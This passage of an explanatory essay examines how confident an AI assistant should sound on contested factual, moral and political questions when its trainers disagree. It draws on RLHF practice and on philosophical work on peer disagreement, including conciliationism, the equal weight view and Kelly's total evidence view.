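# How Confident an AI Should Sound About Questions Its Trainers Disagree On

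## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Users ask them about settled facts and also about contested questions, on which informed people disagree after considering much the same evidence. The people who shape a model disagree about these questions too, but the model gives each user a single answer, which can sound certain, doubtful or noncommittal. How sure it sounds matters partly because so many people use it. Timoneda (2026) notes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that such systems answer political questions for hundreds of millions of people. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the developer Anthropic wants its model to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) warn that a system talking with so many people could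 affect society far more than a single person who nudged others towards the same views.

Suppose a user asks whether abortion should be legal. An assistant could reply flatly that it should. It could reply that it probably should, at least early in pregnancy, and add that the moral arguments are hard to settle. Or it could set out the main positions and leave its own verdict out. Deployed assistants already differ on this. Timoneda put the question to six of them in scripted conversations, with users of varying politics who pressed twice for a direct answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 declined to take a position in 7% of its answers, while the other five declined in 76% to 100% of theirs. (A reply that described both sides without endorsing either counted as declining.)

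Which of these replies is right if the people who trained the assistant would disagree about abortion? That depends on who those people are, how their disagreement gets into the model, what it means for text to sound confident, and what kind of question the user has asked.

### Training and the trainers

Developers usually train an assistant in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in very large collections of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. It can then continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce another question about Germany. Developers next train it on example prompts paired with good answers, and a few thousand pairs can be enough to teach it to respond to a question. The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes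 several answers to the same prompt, and raters, whom the developer pays to compare or score answers, rank them from best to worst. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts the answer people will prefer, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score well on it. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, raters ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and the reward model learned from 33,000 prompts. Developers now also use AI models for some of the comparisons.

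"Trainers" here means everyone whose judgment shapes the model's training: the people who wrote the training text, the raters, and the staff who write the rules for the model's behavior.

Most people who wrote the text used to train models never intended to train anything. Their disagreement reaches the model as the proportion of documents on each side of an issue. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the data behind three open models and found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.7 to 2.6 times in the pre-training text, and by up to 6.3 times in the smaller datasets used in later stages. Across eight policy issues, the balance of stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' stances (an average of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match), and most models showed the pattern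 before the later stages began. Ceron and colleagues caution that this does not establish that changing the text would change the model. The proportions also don't measure informed opinion, because a prolific campaigner counts for far more than an expert who publishes little.

Raters disagree more directly when they rank the same answers differently. Little of this disagreement survives standard practice, which *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes as pooling the comparisons and fitting a single score to them. *CoVal*, a dataset from OpenAI, gives an idea of what pooling can remove. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank replies to value-laden prompts, and to write and rate criteria for a good reply. One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants favored a criterion that the reply should give arguments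 on both sides and let users reach their own conclusion. They also favored a criterion that the reply should weigh the positives and negatives and then reach a conclusion itself. The researchers then distilled the criteria for each prompt into a short list of compatible ones, and for basic income only the request to leave the conclusion to the user remained.

Ratings can also conflict because individual raters are inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. In PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, the median rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of such pairs. Some apparent disagreement among raters may therefore come from this inconsistency, which makes divided ratings weaker evidence of a real dispute than they first appear.

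The rule-writers settle their disagreements before the model is trained on the rules. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have written parts of the company's rulebook, anyone on the staff can propose changes, and a cross-company group approves the final text. OpenAI reports that consensus is often possible once people write the trade-offs down precisely. When it isn't, the final wording doesn't show that anyone disagreed, unless the drafters covered the dispute with a vague phrase or two conflicting principles. Askell and colleagues expect their own document to be unclear or even contradictory in places.

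Such gaps seem to have practical effects. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. Twelve leading models diverged substantially on over 70,000 of them. The researchers also gave three AI judges the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked whether particular replies complied with it. The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may be judge error, but Zhang and colleagues attribute much of it to different readings of the same principles. A model's reading of the rules can also affect training. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses the constitution to write some of its own training data.

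The groups also disagree with each other. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared how members of the public and a model applying the Model Spec ranked replies. The two agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI accepts that on some matters no single default will satisfy everyone.

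### Credence, expressed confidence and calibration

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number between 0 and 1. People can have different credences without taking opposite sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of two people who both accept that global warming is occurring, one much more confidently than the other. Trainers may likewise agree on a verdict but differ over how firmly an assistant should state it.

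Expressed confidence is the degree of belief that a competent reader would take an answer to convey, regardless of what the model computes internally. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) proposes measuring it by how much a speaker who sincerely gave the answer would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the speaker would pay 70 cents, the answer expresses a confidence of 0.7.

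Credence and expressed confidence can differ, as another of their examples shows. An employee who has met the clients is nearly certain that a deal will fail. The boss is convinced that it will close, so the employee says that it might not work out but there is still hope. The employee's credence that the deal will close is close to 0, but the remark expresses much more confidence. A model's prose can mislead in the same way. Asking the model for a percentage may not fix this, because the number it gives need not match the confidence its ordinary sentences convey, as Botas and colleagues point out. A hedge, meaning wording such as "probably" or "the evidence is mixed", lowers expressed confidence whether or not the speaker has any real doubt.

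A speaker who expresses a confidence of 0.5 claims that the considerations for and against balance. A reply that only surveys opinion makes no such claim, though it is easily mistaken for an expression of 0.5. Timoneda therefore distinguishes the two and does not score a refusal to judge as a moderate position. Readers may still guess at a verdict from the order of the arguments or the space each side gets.

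To measure the size of a change in confidence, researchers often convert credences to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. Moving from 0.50 to 0.55 changes the log-odds by about 0.2. Moving from 0.95 to 0.99 is a smaller change in probability, but it changes the log-odds by about 1.65, roughly eight times as much, and so requires correspondingly stronger evidence.

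Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If an assistant attaches 80% to each of many forecasts, it is well calibrated when about 80% of them come true, overconfident when far fewer do, and underconfident when far more do. Ten forecasts are too few to judge this, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and six or fewer about 12% of the time. A forecaster can also be well calibrated and know very little. Where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

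Calibration tests check forecasts against outcomes, and a contested question usually has no agreed outcome. Researchers can measure a model's calibration on questions with known answers, but how far the result applies to other questions depends on the kind of question.

### Factual, moral and political questions

A factual question is about how the world is. The running example is whether daily social media use raises adolescent anxiety and depression scores by more than 0.2 standard deviations, compared with no use. It comes from the claims that Botas and colleagues use in their tests. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and a rise of 0.2 standard deviations would move an adolescent from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

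Much of the research addresses this question only indirectly. *Effects of Social Media Use on Youth and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of earlier reviews, describes the relationship as highly inconsistent between studies, although in one of the reviews it covers, 82.6% of the articles linked social media use with depression. In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, a study of 365 adolescents, those who had ever used social media had higher anxiety and depression scores. Such associations don't show whether social media causes the symptoms or anxious adolescents turn to social media more. The question also sets a threshold of 0.2 for the average effect, and someone could be confident that social media does harm but doubt that the effect is that large.

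One moral question is whether it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. Facts matter here too, such as how pigs and hens live on these farms and what they can feel. But two people could agree on every such fact and still disagree about how much animal suffering counts against human interests, or whether a shopper shares the blame for what a farm does. It isn't obvious that further measurement would settle those disagreements.

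Political questions are about what a government or other public body should do, and most of them mix factual and moral questions. Whether abortion should be legal depends partly on how bans affect the number of abortions and women's health, and partly on the moral status of the fetus and a woman's claim over her own body. It also depends on what the state may enforce, since a person can think abortion is wrong and still oppose a ban. An assistant might have good reason to be confident about some of these parts but not others, and a reply that sounds equally confident throughout would then misstate how confident it should be about at least one of them.

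Political questions also call for action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates disagreement about what to do from disagreement about what to believe. In its example, a doctor's colleagues lean different ways on whether a patient needs surgery or medication, and all of them think it's a close call. The doctor can suspend judgment about which is better but still has to decide what to do, because waiting amounts to not operating. A legislature is in much the same position, and an assistant arguably is too. The assistant can withhold a verdict on abortion, but it has to respond in some way, even if only by refusing.

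### Four views

Proposals about how sure an assistant should sound answer two separate questions: how confident it should be, and how much of that confidence it should show. Some of the proposals can therefore be combined.

Conciliationism is the view that people who disagree with an epistemic peer, someone as well informed and as likely to be right as they are, should move their credence towards the peer's. It implies that an assistant should sound less sure when equally qualified trainers disagree. A rival view is that the assistant's confidence should depend only on the evidence, even if its trainers disagree. Reticence is the policy of explaining a contested question without giving the model's own verdict. The last view is that the assistant should act as a reporter, telling the user how opinion divides and among whom.

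## The case for lowering confidence when equals disagree

Conciliationism starts from the fact that people misjudge evidence. They often can't detect a mistake by rethinking the matter, because they are likely to repeat it. Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) argues that the opinions of other capable people are a partial check on these mistakes, and that anyone who wants accurate beliefs should welcome those opinions.

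Christensen's best-known example is a restaurant bill. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total equally. Two of them do the sum in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each person owes $43, and the other becomes just as confident that each owes $45. The two have often divided bills this way, and when their answers differed, each was right equally often. Tonight neither is unusually tired or has had more wine than the other, and neither feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen concludes that each should give the two figures roughly equal credence.

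When equals disagree, giving their answers roughly equal credence can mean giving each less than 50%, since both could be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two students, Janice and Danny, who know how their past disagreements over math problems turned out. Janice was right in 40% of them, Danny in another 40%, and neither in 20%. If nothing distinguishes their next disagreement from the past ones, Danny should have a credence of about 0.4 in his own answer, even if he was sure of it before they disagreed.

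People already reason this way about equally reliable instruments. In Christensen's example, a person's watch shows 4:10 and a friend's watch of the same make shows 4:20. The difference is equally good evidence that the person's watch is slow and that the friend's is fast, so owning one of them is no reason to trust it more.

Christensen argues that people should not favor their own reasoning just because it feels convincing to them. In his example, two weather forecasters have the same data, the same training and equally good records. Before they start work, both would agree that if their forecasts differ, each is equally likely to have made the mistake. They also know that each will find their own reasoning convincing. One then forecasts a 55% chance of rain and the other 45%. Each finds their own reasoning convincing, but they both expected that, so it gives neither of them a new reason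 to think the other made the mistake.

In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, Feldman asks whether peers who have shared all their evidence can keep their own beliefs and still call each other's reasonable, as some students he describes did with religion. If they could, neither would need to revise their belief. The Uniqueness Thesis implies that they can't, because it holds that a body of evidence justifies at most one of the competing attitudes towards a proposition (Matheson, *Disagreement: Idealized and Everyday*). If so, at least one of two people who disagree over the same evidence has misjudged it, and peers have no grounds for assuming that it was the other person. According to Lougheed (2019), Feldman concluded in a 2006 paper that people should suspend judgment on any belief that a peer disputes.

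Christensen finds uniqueness attractive, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He imagines two doctors who have examined the same patient and read the same research. Only two diagnoses fit. One doctor gives 65% to diagnosis A because it is simpler, while the other gives 65% to diagnosis B because it fits the data slightly better. The treatment for A is excruciating. If the first doctor admits that the evidence supports the colleague's credence just as well, it seems wrong to put the patient through that pain merely because this doctor leans towards A. The doctor should either find fault with how the colleague weighs simplicity against fit or move towards the colleague's view.

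According to conciliationism, even the person who was right should become less confident when a peer disagrees, which can seem perverse. Christensen defends this with the case of a diner of ordinary ability who gets one answer while 17 people at the table who are expert at calculation all get another. The diner would be irrational to stay just as confident, even if the experts had all made a mistake and the diner's answer was correct. In another of his cases, a doctor has just worked out a dosage when she learns that someone had earlier given her a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such tasks. She ought to have a colleague check the dosage, even if she is among the 1% whom the drug doesn't affect, because she can't know that yet. Christensen treats a peer's disagreement as the same kind of evidence, since it raises the probability that the person has made a mistake they can't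 detect themselves.

### The independence principle

Under a principle that Christensen calls Independence in *Disagreement as Evidence*, people should set aside the reasoning behind their own belief about a claim when they decide how much to trust someone else's belief about it. The diner who got $43 therefore can't argue, "We each owe $43, so my friend has made a mistake," because the friend's answer put that figure in doubt. The diner may still use everything else they know, such as the friend's record, training and sobriety.

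The principle still allows people to dismiss an opinion in many cases. Parents tend to overrate their children, so a listener can discount a friend's certainty that her son is the best violinist in the school. That reason doesn't depend on how well the boy plays. In the restaurant case, Christensen thinks the diner can stay confident if the friend says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. The diner has checked the figure against the total, which is far less prone to error than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently hasn't. The diner would have rejected $450 for the same reason if it had been their own answer.

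Christensen takes a harder case from the principle's critics. Both diners work on paper, check their results in several ways and then confirm them on a calculator. One consistently gets $43, and the other says she has consistently gotten $45. Many philosophers feel that the first diner hardly needs to lower their confidence, and it seems that only the disputed calculation could justify this. Christensen offers a justification that doesn't rely on the calculation. Two clear-headed people who had both checked so thoroughly would almost never disagree, so one of them is probably joking, lying or impaired, and each diner can rule these out more easily for themselves than for the other. This reply works here, though he grants that its success depends on whether similar replies are available in related cases.

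*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) gives a separate argument against favoring one's own side. Two friends judge a long series of horse races, and each initially thinks the other is just as good at it. They never learn the official results. Suppose it were reasonable for one of them to be 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about 70 of them and would be almost certain that her record was better than her friend's. She would have concluded this just by comparing two lists of guesses and favoring her own wherever they differed. Elga calls this absurd, and it would be absurd even if she were the better judge, because the comparison gave her no evidence of that.

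He concludes that a peer's opinion should count as much as one's own, which is called the equal weight view. More exactly, after a disagreement, a person should be as confident of being right as they would have been before thinking the question through, if they had known they would disagree in those circumstances. If the friend can't think straight in hot weather and the day was hot, that confidence might be 80%. For Danny and Janice it was 40%.

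The same argument applies to the people who run a training process. Suppose a developer's staff remove some raters as unreliable because those raters rejected the staff's own answers on abortion. The remaining raters will agree with the staff, but their agreement is no evidence that the staff are right. The staff would have a reason independent of the dispute if they instead removed raters for failing arithmetic questions or for answering faster than anyone could read.

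Some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, defend a broader policy called epistemic modesty. They argue that an outsider who knows that two equally well-informed people disagree has no reason to side with either. Being one of the two doesn't make a person's opinion more reliable, so people should treat their own opinion as one among many and give more weight to experts. Defenders also judge a policy by how well it works for everyone who might adopt it. Amateurs who are convinced they have refuted a standard theorem can always conclude that the mathematicians who disagree are fools. If a policy allows this, far more cranks than geniuses will use it to dismiss their critics.

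Modesty still allows people to argue for their own views. Its defenders distinguish between how the arguments strike a person, which they call an impression, and what that person believes after taking everyone else's impressions into account. An economist could keep arguing for an unpopular theory at conferences but give a finance minister a forecast much closer to the profession's average.

An AI assistant is in some ways more like the outsider than like either diner. It has learned from people on both sides, and it has no personal history with a question that might tempt it to favor one of them. It can also assess the evidence itself, but it learned how from the same people's writing and ratings, so its assessment hardly adds a separate opinion, as a stranger at the next table could.

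### Three ways to meet in the middle

Conciliationists often speak of splitting the difference, but there are several rules for combining credences, and they can give very different results. Suppose two peers have credences of 0.9 and 0.6 in the same claim. The plain average is 0.75. Another rule averages their log-odds, which is the same as multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. Odds of 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 then give about 3.7 to 1, or a credence of 0.79. A third rule, which Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn, Hitchcock and Velasco defended in 2016, multiplies the odds without taking the root. This gives 13.5 to 1, or a credence of 0.93, which is higher than either peer's.

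| Credences | Plain average | Log-odds average | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.999 |

All three rules give the same result when the credences mirror each other, as they do in the weather example. That may be why the choice of rule looks unimportant in the standard cases.

The plain average suits someone who thinks that exactly one of the two peers has judged the evidence correctly and has no idea which. If the right credence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.6, the average is 0.75. One drawback is that the result can depend on whether the peers average before or after updating on new evidence, and that order shouldn't matter. If both peers learn something that doubles the odds of the claim, they reach 0.857 by averaging first and 0.849 by updating first, though the gap is small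 here.

Averaging the log-odds removes that problem. It makes most sense when both peers are judging the same evidence and each is as likely to overestimate its support for the claim as to underestimate it. Their credences are then like two measurements of one quantity, and the average is a better estimate than either alone. As with the plain average, the result always falls between the two credences.

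Multiplying the odds assumes that each person has separate evidence. Christensen describes two pollsters who survey different but comparable samples. If both polls favor the same candidate, together they support that candidate more strongly than either does alone, even if one shows only a narrow lead. The rule also assumes that both people started from even odds. If they shared some other starting odds, multiplying would count those odds twice, so the product has to be divided by them once. If both began at 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, dividing the product of 13.5 by 4 gives about 3.4 to 1, or 0.77. This is below 0.9 because the person now at 0.6 must have seen evidence against the claim.

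Two peers with the same evidence can have reason to become more confident than either was alone. Christensen imagines a doctor who is 97% confident of a dosage and would be more confident if she didn't know that doctors make mistakes. A colleague independently reaches 96% confidence in the same dosage. Any average of the two would lower the first doctor's confidence, but Christensen concludes that it should rise, because the second opinion makes a mistake less likely. Elga likewise says that his view doesn't in general require averaging. Matheson adds that splitting the difference makes sense only between reliable peers. Two small children can be peers on a question of philosophy, but the midpoint of their opinions would still be worthless.

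The right rule therefore depends on what the people had in common. Raters who compare the same two answers read the same text, so multiplying their odds as if each had separate evidence would give far too extreme a result. But if they judged separately, their agreement should justify more confidence than the average of their estimates.

### Why independence matters more than numbers

The difference is much greater in a large group. Suppose 100 raters answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely before the votes are counted. Each rater has a 60% chance of being right, and they split 60 to 40 in favor of yes. A rater is 1.5 times as likely to vote yes if yes is correct as if it isn't, so each yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by 1.5 and each no vote divides them by 1.5. If the raters judged independently, the 40 no votes cancel 40 of the yes votes, and the remaining 20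 give odds of 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300 to 1. That would justify a credence of 0.9997 in yes, even though 40% of the raters voted no.

Now suppose the raters form five blocs of 20. The members of a bloc all vote alike, perhaps because they rely on the same newspaper, and each bloc has a 60% chance of being right. Three blocs say yes and two say no. The count is again 60 to 40, but there are only five independent judgments. Two of the yes blocs cancel the two no blocs, and the remaining yes bloc gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or a credence of 0.6.

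Someone who saw only the totals couldn't tell these cases apart, and the dependence between raters can look small. In the bloc case, each rater always votes with 19 of the other 99 and independently of the other 80. The average correlation between two raters is only about 0.19, yet the 100 opinions provide only as much evidence as five independent ones.

The odds also depend heavily on how reliable the raters are. If each independent rater is right 52% of the time instead of 60%, a 60–40 split gives odds of only about 5 to 1. If each is right 50% of the time, the split provides no evidence. Individual raters in the PRISM dataset were inconsistent, which is a reason to doubt that individual ratings on value-laden prompts carry much information.

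Conciliationists accept that the number of peers who disagree can be decisive. Elga says that if someone's 99 peers have all assessed a question independently, their verdict should far outweigh that person's own. He adds that a full account must consider how independently the peers reached their conclusions. The degree of independence can reduce the pressure to change one's mind as well as increase it. For example, a thousand critics who all repeat one article add little to the article itself.

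Human ratings and training text are both likely to be far from independent. Raters on one project usually follow the same written instructions. If those instructions tell them to prefer balanced answers, and 90% of them prefer the balanced answer about abortion, the result mostly reflects one decision by whoever wrote the instructions. Raters may also share a language, a level of education and a set of news sources. Hiring more people from the same pool does little to correct shared errors, and a smaller group with more varied backgrounds could be more informative.

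Training text contains similar repetition. Hundreds of websites may print the same news agency report, and others then paraphrase it. Developers commonly delete exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to detect. A model that based its confidence only on how often it had read a claim would count every repetition as independent evidence.

Replacing human raters with AI models may not help. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had nine models from eight laboratories place political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on 21-point scales. The models agreed closely, scoring about 0.87 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But Gara warns that models trained on overlapping data can share a bias, and that no statistic computed from the models alone can detect it. Detecting it would require a check from outside the panel, for instance by people who know the parties well.

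An assistant that followed the equal weight view would therefore need to know how its trainers split and have some idea of how many independent judgments lie behind each side and how good they are. Without that, a 60–40 split among 100 raters could justify anything from near-certainty to 50% confidence. Even the common-sense reading, that the claim is 60% likely to be true, depends on a guess about how the raters came to agree.

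### The charge of scepticism

Critics object that conciliationism would leave people with hardly any firm opinions. On most important questions in politics, religion and philosophy, anyone can find equally clever, informed and honest people who disagree with them. Christensen quotes the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who argues that philosophers must be able to hold a thesis with good reason even though equally qualified colleagues reject it. Otherwise, he thinks, they would have to become sceptics about philosophy altogether. As Elga puts the worry, the equal weight view seems to require people with convictions on such matters to "kiss them goodbye".

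Christensen replies that disagreement is unevenly spread. Peers don't seriously dispute large parts of mathematics, science and everyday knowledge, so on his view people can stay confident about them. Disagreement is common where the evidence is thin or where people are bad at judging it. He argues that people should be less sure in those areas, and he counts philosophy among them. He accepts that if half of his peers read his own paper carefully and remained unconvinced, he would have to become less confident of its conclusions, unless he had an independent reason to think the mistake was theirs.

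Matheson goes further and holds, according to a *Symposium Introduction* from Syndicate, that people often have no justification for their beliefs on controversial matters. Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, accepts that suspending judgment may be the rational response even to disputes over fundamental principles. He considers this one rational way to resolve a disagreement and denies that it has troubling implications.

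Less drastic replies would limit how much people have to give up. One is that people can often lower their confidence in a claim and still think it is probably true. For example, if one person's credence is 0.95 and a peer's is 0.4, the plain average is about 0.68. Elga argues that real peers on controversial questions are rarer than they appear, because people who disagree about one such question usually disagree about many related ones. Others dispute this, and if they are right, the view requires more doubt than he admits.

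Christensen raises a more extreme version of the objection against his own principle. A challenger might dispute nearly everything a person believes, including that the person can think straight. If Independence makes the person set aside everything in dispute, they have nothing left with which to judge the challenger. Christensen tentatively answers that people need to lower their confidence only as far as they have strong, independent reasons to think the other person is likely to be right. The diner has such reasons because the friend has a long record of correct sums, but the person facing this challenger has none. By the same reasoning, an assistant whose user rejects everything it says wouldn't have to become less sure just because the user persists.

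For assistants, the objection that this view leads to scepticism applies mainly to contested questions. An assistant that follows the view can still be confident about the boiling point of water or the safety of a well-tested vaccine, even if someone on the internet disagrees. On questions that divide informed and careful people, the view does require less confidence than most of them show. That is a flaw only if their confidence was justified, and the objection doesn't establish that it was.

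### Answers to the three example questions

The social media question comes closest to the cases for which philosophers designed the view. Suppose, for illustration, that the well-informed people among a model's trainers fall into two camps. One gives a credence of 0.6 to the claim that daily use raises adolescent anxiety and depression scores by more than 0.2 standard deviations, and the other gives it 0.2. Both camps have read largely the same studies, so averaging suits this case better than multiplying the odds, which would give 0.27. Either average gives about 0.4, so the assistant should say that an effect of that size is possible but somewhat less likely than not. It could still say firmly that the studies conflict, because few informed people would deny that.

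The assistant could speak plainly about how factory-farmed animals live, as far as informed people agree on it. If equally careful people remain divided about whether eating the meat is wrong, the assistant's confidence that it is wrong should be somewhere in the middle. But the assistant shouldn't just count the people on each side. Most people eat meat and have a stake in finding it acceptable. If that stake distorts their judgment, the assistant has a reason to discount their opinions that doesn't depend on the moral arguments. The same test applies to committed campaigners on the other side, so discounting could move the answer in either direction, depending on which bias is stronger.

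If equals who had formed their views independently disagreed about abortion, an assistant couldn't flatly say that abortion should or shouldn't be legal. With a credence near 0.5, it would say that it finds the considerations closely balanced, and perhaps that it is surer about some cases, such as a pregnancy that threatens the woman's life. Elga doubts that people on opposite sides of this dispute usually count as peers, so he wouldn't expect most of them to end up near the middle.

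## The case for following the evidence whoever disagrees

Conciliationism makes a person's confidence depend partly on other people's opinions. Its critics object that those opinions don't change what the original evidence supports. If the studies of social media support a conclusion, they still support it after half the raters have disagreed. The critics differ over how much, if at all, a peer's disagreement should count.

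### Standing firm

The steadfast view holds that people may keep their credence when a peer disagrees. Van Inwagen defends it by appealing to private evidence. Someone assessing an argument may have an insight they can't put into words, and if their opponent lacks it, the two don't share all their evidence. Michael Huemer argues that a person's own experience is stronger evidence for them than anyone else's is.

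But the opponent has private evidence too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Feldman's example of two people with equally good eyesight looking out over a college lawn. One seems to see the dean standing there, and the other sees nobody. Neither can share their visual experience, yet it would be odd for either to stay confident.

Other defenders appeal to self-trust. People must use their own faculties to judge anything, including how reliable a peer is, so they can't avoid trusting themselves to some degree. But if that were enough to justify keeping a belief when a peer disagrees, it would also justify a novice in keeping one when an expert disagrees.

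Neither argument gives an AI assistant much support. It may have learned patterns from its training text that it can't fully put into words, but what a specialist learns from years of practice is just as hard to put into words.

In *The Puzzle of Scientific Disagreement*, Cocchiaro and Trpin give a more practical defense of firmness. They argue that it is often appropriate for scientists to hold firm while an inquiry continues. If two teams disagree about the mechanism behind a rare disease, it may be better for each to pursue its own idea than for both to settle early on a false one. Conciliation is often more reasonable when nobody can gather more evidence, as when two friends disagree about whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover. An assistant answering a question is rarely in the position of a research team. The user usually wants the best current estimate, and giving millions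 of people the same firm answer does nothing to keep rival ideas under investigation.

### The right reasons view

*The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Kelly, 2006) defends a stricter position, known as the right reasons view. On this view, a peer who has judged the shared evidence correctly should keep their credence, but one who has misjudged it should change theirs, so the view doesn't justify stubbornness in general.

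Conciliationists argue that neither peer has any reason to favor their own side, since their positions are symmetrical. Kelly answers that their positions were symmetrical only until they assessed the evidence. If one of them assessed it better, that is a relevant difference, even though they remain equally able in general.

Kelly also suspects that people who count a peer's opinion alongside the evidence behind it are counting that evidence twice. Insurers consider whether a driver is a teenager because teenagers as a group drive more recklessly. If an insurer knew exactly how recklessly one teenager drove, the driver's age would add nothing. Similarly, a peer's opinion is a useful sign of what the evidence supports to someone who hasn't seen it, but perhaps not to someone who has. Kelly doesn't consider this argument decisive, and conciliationists reject it. They point out that a forensic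 expert's verdict seems to strengthen the case against a defendant, even for people who have the same forensic evidence.

He also argues that whether people disagree can be an accident. He imagines a tyrant who kills everyone on one side of a philosophical dispute. The survivors all agree, but their arguments are no better than before. Similarly, if a developer happened to hire only raters who support legal abortion, the raters wouldn't disagree about it, but the case for legal abortion would be just as strong as before. Christensen replies that an actual disagreement shows that somebody has made a mistake, while a merely possible one only reminds people that they can make mistakes, which they already knew.

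Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* that mistakes about what rationality requires are failures of rationality, and he uses this thesis to support the right reasons view. Suppose a juror correctly sees that the evidence establishes guilt, and the other jurors then persuade her that this conclusion would be irrational. If Titelbaum is right, her new belief about what is rational is irrational, however many jurors share it, so their disagreement can't make it rational for her to give up her correct reading of the evidence.

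These arguments imply that a diner who correctly worked out that everyone owes $43 could ignore the friend who got $45, and even a whole table of experts who agreed with the friend. Many philosophers find that conclusion unacceptable.

### The total evidence view

Kelly came to share some of these doubts. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly, 2011) describes a mathematician who proves a well-known conjecture and is rightly almost certain of it. She shows the proof to one colleague after another, and each independently declares it unsound. The proof is correct, but she would be unreasonable to stay almost certain, because she has no independent way to tell who made the mistake. And if the verdict of the whole profession should lower her confidence, the first colleague's should lower it a little.

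Kelly therefore proposes the total evidence view, on which people should consider both the original evidence and what their peers concluded from it. His main case against equal weight involves two peers who share a large body of evidence. One has a credence of 0.8 in a hypothesis and the other has 0.2. The equal weight view requires both to move to 0.5, whatever the evidence is. Suppose the evidence supports 0.2. One peer has read it correctly and the other has badly overestimated its support for the hypothesis, yet both must move by 0.3. Kelly accepts that the peer at 0.2 should become somewhat more confident of the hypothesis, but he denies that the two should move equally far.

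He gives no formula, but a simple one shows how such a view could work. Let the evidence count for as much as two opinions, and take a weighted average:

(2 × 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.35

The peer who was right moves by 0.15 and the peer who was wrong by 0.45. If 20 peers split evenly between 0.8 and 0.2, the result is 0.47, because the same evidence is now weighed against 20 opinions. Kelly agrees that when enough peers have judged independently, their opinions can outweigh the original evidence almost completely.

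But real peers have often influenced each other. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Their teachers had evidently swayed them, so the number of philosophers on each side was weak evidence. Similarly, the less independent a model's raters are, the more the original evidence should count compared with their ratings.

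The equal weight view also affects what people should conclude when they agree. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but two peers misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. On the equal weight view, they can reasonably settle on 0.8, although their shared evidence points the other way. Giving that evidence the same weight as before yields 0.55. Conciliationists can reply that misleading evidence is still evidence. A logician with a good record can reasonably trust a proof that a capable colleague also approves, even if both have missed a subtle error.

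The formula has a serious weakness as a guide, because using it requires knowing what the evidence supports, which is what the peers disagree about. The peer at 0.8 thinks the evidence supports 0.8, so when she applies the formula she gets 0.65 instead of 0.35. The total evidence view may describe the right answer correctly, but it gives someone who has misread the evidence no reliable way to find it.

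Kelly also answers Elga's argument about the two friends who judge horse races. That argument works against people who favor their own opinion in every disagreement, but the total evidence view doesn't allow them to do that. It does allow people to learn from disputes that someone isn't their peer. Suppose a student seems sensible at the first meeting of a seminar but then spends the term defending weak arguments badly. Kelly thinks a classmate can reasonably stop regarding him as a peer, even if the only grounds come from the questions they dispute. Christensen's independence principle would forbid this. Kelly admits that a dogmatic classmate could get the same impression of someone whose arguments were good. A developer who removed raters for their answers on abortion would face this problem, because the staff would feel equally justified whether or not they were right.

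### Disagreement about disagreement

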